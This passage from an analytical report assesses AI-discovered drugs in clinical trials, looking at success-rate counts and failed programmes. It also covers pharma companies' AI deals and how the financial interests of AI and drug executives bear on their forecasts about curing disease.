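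Rentosertib's early research was fast, but its clinical development may take about as long as usual. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* compares the drug's 18 months of early research with a typical four to five years, a saving of about three years. Phase 1 began in 2021, and the last phase 2a visit took place in August 2024, according to Springer Nature Communities. The first phase 3 patient took a dose 25 months later. If enrolment takes a year, the last patient will finish treatment in late 2028, and approval could follow about a year after that. Clinical development would then have taken about eight years, close to the median of 8.3 years that *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives for drugs in general. American approval could take longer if all the patients are in China, because the FDA usually wants evidence that applies to American patients.

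### Generate's asthma antibody

Generate:Biomedicines, an American company, used generative AI to improve GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma. Like tezepelumab, an AstraZeneca and Amgen drug approved in 2021, it blocks an immune signal called TSLP. Patients inject tezepelumab every four weeks, while Generate hopes that one injection of GB-0895 will last six months. Since the target was already proven, the company skipped a separate phase 2 trial. In late 2025 it announced two phase 3 trials with a total of about 1,600 patients. Each patient takes part for a year, so results are unlikely before 2027.

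Skipping phase 2 could save several years, but only because earlier researchers had already shown in patients that blocking TSLP works. Because of Generate's trials, Insilico can claim to be first in phase 3 only by excluding antibodies that AI improved.

### Drugs that companies dropped

The American company Recursion trains software to recognise sick cells in microscope images, then searches for compounds that make them look healthy again. It used this method to identify an existing compound, REC-994, as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain. In a phase 2 trial of 62 patients the compound was safe, and early scans suggested that the highest dose might shrink the clusters. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped REC-994 in May 2025. It abandoned two other drugs at the same time, one for an inherited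 disease that causes nerve tumours and one for a bowel infection. *AI in Drug Discovery* links REC-994's limited efficacy to the wider cuts in the company's pipeline.

The American company Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*). BenevolentAI's own eczema drug also failed to help patients.

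Companies stopped developing other drugs for reasons that reveal less about AI. The British company Exscientia ended a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of that type would not work well enough. Exscientia and the Japanese drugmaker Sumitomo dropped DSP-1181, which they had designed for obsessive-compulsive disorder, although it looked safe in phase 1. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* points out that companies often drop drugs because of efficacy, competition or strategy, even when the molecule is sound.

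These failures show that AI does not make success routine, but they do not suggest that AI-discovered drugs do worse than others. About seven in ten drugs of all kinds fail phase 2. A fair comparison would also count the AI-discovered drugs that succeeded.

### What the counts show

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, most of them at Boston Consulting Group, published the best-known count in 2024. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, they found 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015, and 67 of these were still in trials in 2023. By the end of that year, 24 had completed phase 1, and *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 21 of them, or 88 percent, succeeded. The usual phase 1 success rate is 40 to 65 percent. In phase 2, four of ten molecules succeeded.

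The phase 1 result is probably not luck. If the molecules' true success rate were 65 percent, 21 or more successes out of 24 would occur only about once in 75 tries. The phase 2 result is much less clear. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* cites an analysis by the data company PitchBook, which notes that the 40 percent success rate is higher than the current industry average of 29 percent. But if the true rate were 29 percent, four or more successes in ten would still occur about a third of the time. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent.

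The larger problem is that the drugs being compared may not be comparable. Jayatunga's team compared molecules from companies built around AI with historical averages for the whole industry. Andreas Bender, a drug researcher and longtime critic of such comparisons, and his colleagues argue that most AI programmes work on familiar biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. The counts also depend on how success is defined. DSP-1181 counts as a phase 1 success if a good safety result is enough, but as a failure if the drug also has to move on to phase 2.

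The newest count, from May 2026, deals with part of this problem. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a comparison between small drug companies that used AI and similar companies that did not. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI group's drugs passed phase 1, a much higher share than in the other group. The two groups did about equally well in phase 2, and too few AI drugs had finished phase 3 to analyse. The researchers checked that AI had played a part in each programme, which made the sample more reliable but small. In most programmes, AI had designed a molecule for a known target. In fewer, it had found the target, and in only a handful had it done both.

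*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a simple explanation that fits both counts. Design software is good at producing safe, well-behaved molecules, which helps in phase 1, but it does not establish whether acting on the target will help patients. If AI had merely pushed weak drugs through phase 1, more of them should have failed in phase 2, and Roland stresses that this did not happen.

A higher phase 1 success rate still saves less than it might seem. The table shows how many drugs must enter each phase for every approval, based on the industry's success rates from the previous section.

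| Assumption | Enter phase 1 | Enter phase 2 | Enter phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry rates | 15.0 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| 75 percent pass phase 1 | 9.4 | 7.1 | 2.0 |
| Twice as many pass phase 2 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Raising the phase 1 success rate to 75 percent means five or six fewer small trials per approved drug but doesn't reduce the number of larger ones. Doubling the phase 2 success rate halves the number of drugs a company has to take through phase 2, and avoids even more phase 1 trials. Bender and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a 2026 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, where they call AI's clinical impact so far "disappointingly limited". Co-author David Shaywitz writes in Timmerman Report's *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that when they modelled equal improvements across drug development, better clinical success, especially around phase 2, had the greatest effect.

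Shaywitz adds that much AI work still goes into the earlier search for molecules that bind. AI does best when it has plenty of relevant data, a clear goal, and feedback that is fast, cheap and trustworthy. Binding experiments meet all of these conditions, while tests of whether a drug helps patients with a slowly progressing disease meet almost none.

### Where Isomorphic Labs stands

Demis Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2021. On 17 November 2026, Isomorphic announced that it had raised $5 billion, its second multibillion-dollar round in six months (Taylor, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5B series C months after $2.1B round*). It has raised $7.7 billion over three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

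Isomorphic Labs has not yet tested a drug in people. It reports positive preclinical results in cancer and immune diseases (Isomorphic Labs, 2026), and Hassabis says the money will help move its first programmes "towards clinical trials". *MIT Technology Review* noted on 4 December that no human trials had begun, as Newsroom America reported.

Five years without a trial is not unusually long for a new drug company, especially one that has also had to build its design software. But in January 2025 Hassabis had hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year.

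If Isomorphic's first drug enters trials in early 2027, takes the median 7.2 years to reach an application for approval, and then spends a year in review, it would go on sale in 2035. Hassabis thought the end of disease might be within reach at about that time.

### The age of the drugs now in late trials

The Wall Street Journal's *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* (2026) attributes the hope that stronger models will solve intractable problems to the tech industry's recent history. The trial results so far cannot rule this out, because nobody used today's models to design the drugs now in late trials. Zasocitinib was in phase 2 in 2021. Rentosertib entered phase 1 that year, and its designers used an older kind of generative model, in which one network proposes molecules and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They chose the molecule before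 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 for general use, and years before general models such as Claude could design proteins.

The lack of approvals is weak evidence even about the older models. With a median of 8.3 years in clinical development, a drug approved in December 2026 would typically have entered trials in 2018, when very few AI-discovered molecules had. Suppose that five of them had started early enough to have a real chance by now. If each had the 7.9 percent chance of approval that *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier* gives for ordinary drugs, the chance of seeing no approvals would be

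0.921⁵ ≈ 0.66.

If AI had doubled each drug's chance of approval, the probability of no approvals would be 0.842⁵, or about 0.42. No approvals is therefore a fairly likely result either way, and is only weak evidence that AI had not helped.

The same delay weakens the case for optimism. Anthropic's Amodei can fairly say that current models are much better than those used for rentosertib, but he has no patient results showing that drugs designed with the newer models will do better. AI companies also promised faster development, and the long wait is some evidence against that. Insilico now has 31 candidates, which took an average of 12 to 18 months each to develop. Thirteen have permission for human trials, and only rentosertib has reached phase 3.

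Phase 2 results, the better test of AI's choice of targets, will arrive before approvals. If a drug designed with late-2026 models enters phase 1 at the start of 2028 and its trials take as long as the recent average, it would finish phase 2 near the end of 2033, three years before Amodei's deadline.

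## Where drugmakers spend on AI, and what each side stands to gain

Drug companies have to decide how much to spend on AI long before trials show whether it helps patients. Their contracts are a useful check on their executives' public remarks because contracts, unlike remarks, cost the companies money.

### The main agreements

In January 2026 Eli Lilly and the American chipmaker Nvidia announced a joint laboratory near San Francisco. According to Nvidia (2026), the companies will together invest up to $1 billion over five years in staff, equipment and computing. Bloomberg's headline, *Nvidia to Invest $1 Billion in AI Drug Laboratory With Eli Lilly* (2026), attributes the whole sum to Nvidia, but the companies did not explain how they would divide the cost. Some of the money will probably return to Nvidia, because the laboratory will run on its hardware and software.

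Lilly and Nvidia's commitment to the laboratory comes to at most $200 million a year, less than AstraZeneca pays for one phase 3 trial. Even if Lilly paid the full amount, it would be less than 2 percent of the about $11 billion Lilly spent on research and development in 2024. Lilly also spends money on AI outside the laboratory, including on a supercomputer it announced in 2025.

The partners want Lilly's automated laboratories to run experiments around the clock. The results will train models that help scientists choose the next experiments. Lilly is therefore paying to produce the kind of biological data that drug executives say is missing. The plan also suits its chief executive, David Ricks, who prefers models built specially for biology and chemistry. In the January announcement he said the partnership "could reinvent drug discovery as we know it", but in November he expected "steady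 and incremental" progress.

Bristol Myers Squibb (2026) announced in May that it would give more than 30,000 employees access to Anthropic's Claude. It did not publish a price. Its engineers and data scientists will use Claude to write software. For research, trial documents, manufacturing and sales, the company says only that it "will evaluate the potential" for Claude to carry out parts of the work. Greg Meyers, its chief digital officer, called AI the "single most powerful opportunity we have" to speed up the company's mission, but made no forecast about cures. The company also uses models from other suppliers.

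The Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk chose OpenAI. Novo Nordisk (2026) said in April that it would begin with pilot projects in research, manufacturing and sales, and reach "full integration by the end of 2026". Bloomberg's *Novo Taps OpenAI to Speed Development of New Obesity Drugs* (2026) adds that the company disclosed no financial terms and is trying to win back obesity market share from Lilly.

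Sanofi also works with OpenAI, under an agreement it announced in May 2024 with Formation Bio, an American company that uses AI to develop drugs (Sanofi, 2024). Sanofi agreed to provide some of its own data for building custom models. In June 2026 it signed a deal with the French AI company Owkin. Debbarma (2026), in *Sanofi and Owkin partner to develop next-generation biopharma AI agents*, reports that Sanofi took a five-year licence for Owkin's drug research software. The two companies had already had a €90 million collaboration since 2021 to find cancer targets and identify groups of patients.

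A company can sign such agreements without believing that AI will end disease. Suppose an AI subscription costs $1,000 a year per employee, and an average employee costs the company $150,000. The company breaks even if AI saves each person 0.7 percent of their time, or about three minutes a day. At ten times the price, AI would need to save each person about half an hour a day. So it is consistent for Leiden, Ricks and Soriot to dismiss the ten-year forecast while their industry buys AI for almost every department.

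### Savings in offices and factories

Pfizer's Chris Boshoff described this kind of everyday use to *MIT Technology Review* for its December article "Here's how AI is hijacking the drug industry from the inside". According to Newsroom America, he said Pfizer already uses AI "for everything", including drafting documents and summarising safety reports. His phrase "creeping into everything" refers to many small changes to existing work. He gave no figure for the time saved.

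The saving on safety reports depends on how much checking people still do. If a person needs 30 minutes to read and summarise a report, and 10 minutes to check a summary written by AI, then 5,000 reports take about 830 hours instead of 2,500. That frees roughly one full-time employee for a year. Pfizer would also need to know how often the software leaves out something important, because one missed warning about a dangerous side effect could cost far more than a year's salary.

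AI that helps a drugmaker finish documents sooner can be worth more than the writers' time it saves, even if it never finds a new medicine. When a trial ends, the company closes the trial's database to further changes, analyses the results and writes its application to regulators. Bristol Myers Squibb hopes Claude can shorten this period. Saving three months would make a 12-year programme only 2 percent shorter, but the patent would still expire on the same date, so the company would have three more months to sell the drug without competition from copies. For a drug with sales of $1 billion a year, that is about $250 million in extra revenue.

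Lilly has also simulated a production line for tirzepatide, which it sells for diabetes as Mounjaro and for obesity as Zepbound. Such a simulation, often called a digital twin, lets engineers try out changes without stopping the real line. If one machine fills 300 injection pens a minute, the next assembles 240 and the last packs 280, the line can produce only 240 a minute. Raising assembly to 280 would increase output by 17 percent, but a faster filling machine would add nothing. A simulation is more useful for real lines, where output is harder to work out by hand because machines jam, batches vary and workers change shifts.

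Extra output would have been especially valuable between late 2022 and late 2024, when the FDA listed tirzepatide as in short supply. It is also easy to measure, since manufacturers count the doses they make. In their January announcement, Lilly and Nvidia described how they could simulate and improve whole supply chains, but gave no figures for additional doses. Higher output would help more patients get an existing drug, but it would not make new drugs easier to discover.

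### Which gains companies have measured

Novartis reports savings of up to two years before human trials, and Kahan calls such achievements measurable. But "up to" describes the best case. If one project in ten saved two years and the others saved nothing, the claim would be true, but the average saving would be less than three months. To show a typical saving, Novartis would have to publish how long similar projects took with and without AI, including abandoned ones.

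Sanofi makes a more specific claim. It says AI let it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug, saving at least a year. But that saving is the company's estimate of how long the skipped study would have taken.

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly about gains the companies expect. Bristol Myers Squibb warned investors that the benefits "may not be realized", and Lilly included a similar warning in the Nvidia announcement. These warnings are weak evidence of private doubts at either company, because American companies routinely attach them to forecasts for legal protection.

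Marc Raynaud and colleagues take a similar view of AI in clinical trials in a September review in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*. *How AI is changing the pharmaceutical industry* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that they think AI could help recruit patients, organise evidence and decide sooner whether a treatment deserves more testing. They also want people to validate and oversee these tools before anyone relies on the promised savings.

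A drugmaker could get better measurements by following the example of the Mass General Brigham recruitment study. It could randomly assign half of its safety reports to staff who use AI and the rest to staff who don't, then compare hours spent and errors made. This would take weeks, whereas testing whether AI finds better drugs takes years.

### What the AI companies stand to gain

Amodei made his strongest forecast in a video for investors while Anthropic was marketing its shares, so he had an obvious reason to be optimistic. Investors pay for the profits they expect, and a company that might end cancer could be worth much more than one that only sells software for writing reports.

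The share sale cannot explain where the forecast came from, though, because Amodei had made much the same central prediction two years earlier in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Anthropic was already raising money from private investors then, so he had some financial interest all along. The sale better explains the change in wording from "could" in September to "will" in November.

Amodei also had a reason to be careful, because an exaggeration in that video carried more legal risk than one in an ordinary press release. Bristol Myers Squibb and Lilly attached their warnings under a 1995 American law that protects companies from many lawsuits over forecasts that prove wrong, but the law does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering. Saying "I think" before giving his date may have reduced the risk, since courts give some protection to sincere opinions.

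Anthropic has backed its forecast with some spending. According to 金融界, it bought a biotechnology company that had been operating in secret, then a one-person company that relied on AI for almost everything. 赵 reports that it is also building laboratories for its own drug programmes. OpenAI announced in October that it was buying an AI drug discovery company. The purchases suggest that both companies expect AI to help find drugs. They are weaker evidence that either expects to end most disease within ten years, because a few successful drugs could repay the cost.

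They also put Anthropic in an awkward position with its customers. It sells Claude to Bristol Myers Squibb for use with decades of confidential research data, while developing drugs that might compete with that company's products. Anthropic therefore gains from persuading investors that it can become a drugmaker, and from persuading drugmakers that it is a safe supplier.

Other investors also stand to gain from optimism about AI. 金融界 cites McKinsey's estimate that venture capital and private equity firms put $8.4 billion into AI drug discovery in 2025, about twice as much as two years earlier. Many of these firms will need to sell their holdings to buyers who still expect large returns.

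### What the drugmakers stand to gain

A large drugmaker's advantages include factories, a sales force, and experience with trials and regulators. If AI makes promising molecules cheap and plentiful, these advantages become more valuable, because every new molecule still needs them. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* noted that a drug company may need several thousand salespeople and that the technology industry has never built a successful drug company. Executives who emphasise how slow trials are are also telling investors that their companies will be hard to replace.

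Scepticism can also help a drugmaker negotiate. If it doubts an AI company's methods, it can offer little money up front and tie the rest to results, as AstraZeneca did with insitro. Long and costly development is also one of the industry's main arguments for high prices. And a company that sells daily tablets or weekly injections for a chronic disease would lose sales if someone else cured it, though it would gain enormously if it owned the cure.

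But drugmakers also benefit from appearing advanced in AI. Sanofi announced in 2024 that it wanted to be the first biopharma company "powered by AI at scale". Sanofi (2026) repeated the ambition, adding the words "R&D-driven", when it exhibited at the VivaTech technology fair. Novo Nordisk has a rival to catch up with, so a partnership that promises speed is good news for its shareholders. A drugmaker probably gains most from saying that AI works very well in the hands of an experienced drug company. Several executives have said something close to that, and it may be true even though it benefits their companies.

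Jeff Leiden's account of the 50 AI companies also makes Vertex look good, since it implies that Vertex's scientists are hard to replace. Gary Marcus, who is not a drug executive, has a reputation to defend as a critic of AI companies. He attacked the video just after publishing an essay on why he would not buy Anthropic's shares.

Vas Narasimhan has interests on both sides. He runs Novartis and joined Anthropic's board in April 2026, according to 自由時報. Novartis also works with Isomorphic Labs. Narasimhan's doubts about the ten-year forecast were published four days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when they could only have made the company's story less exciting. People are usually more believable when they speak against their own interest. But Novartis would benefit if trials remained hard to replace, so his board seat does not make him a neutral judge. He expects AI's real effect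 to fall between the AI companies' hopes and the drug industry's scepticism, as 赵 reports.

### How much an interest should count

An interest makes a statement less informative, because the speaker might have made it whether or not it was true. Suppose a claim has a 10 percent chance of being true. A speaker with a strong interest would make it 95 percent of the time if it were true and 80 percent of the time if it were false. After hearing the speaker make it, the chance that it is true is

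(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12.

The statement has barely changed the odds, but it has not lowered them. If a neutral expert would make the same claim 90 percent of the time when it was true and 10 percent of the time when it was false, hearing it would raise the chance to 50 percent. Amodei's wish to sell shares is therefore a good reason to give his word little weight, but it doesn't give us much reason to think he is wrong. The same applies to a drug executive who says trials cannot go faster. In both cases we have to judge the claim mainly by the evidence behind it, and claims differ greatly in how easily outsiders can examine that evidence.

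| Statement | What could check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA has approved no drug designed entirely by AI | Approval records and the history of each drug's design | Now |
| Isomorphic Labs has not begun human trials | Trial registers and the company's announcements | Now |
| Novo Nordisk will fully integrate OpenAI's models by the end of 2026 | An account of which teams use them, and for what | Early 2027 |
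| About 50 AI companies failed to find Vertex a usable drug | The task, dates and results of the test | When Vertex publishes them |
| AI saves Novartis up to two years before trials | Dates for comparable projects | When Novartis publishes them |
| AI can cut development from 12 years to 8 within a decade | Average development times across the industry | About 2036 |
| Cancer and other diseases will be relics of the past | Deaths, new cases and numbers of patients | By the end of 2036 |
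| Science understands 5 percent of human biology | Nothing, without an agreed way to count | Unknown |

Even the easy checks need care. American law does not generally require companies to register phase 1 trials, so a missing registry entry would not prove that Isomorphic had none. Novo Nordisk could declare "full integration" once every employee has a login, or wait until it has changed how it runs its laboratories.

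The cancer part of Amodei's forecast is the easiest to check, because he gave a number in his 2024 essay. He thought cancer deaths could fall by 95 percent, which would reduce them from about 9.7 million in 2022 to fewer than 500,000 a year.
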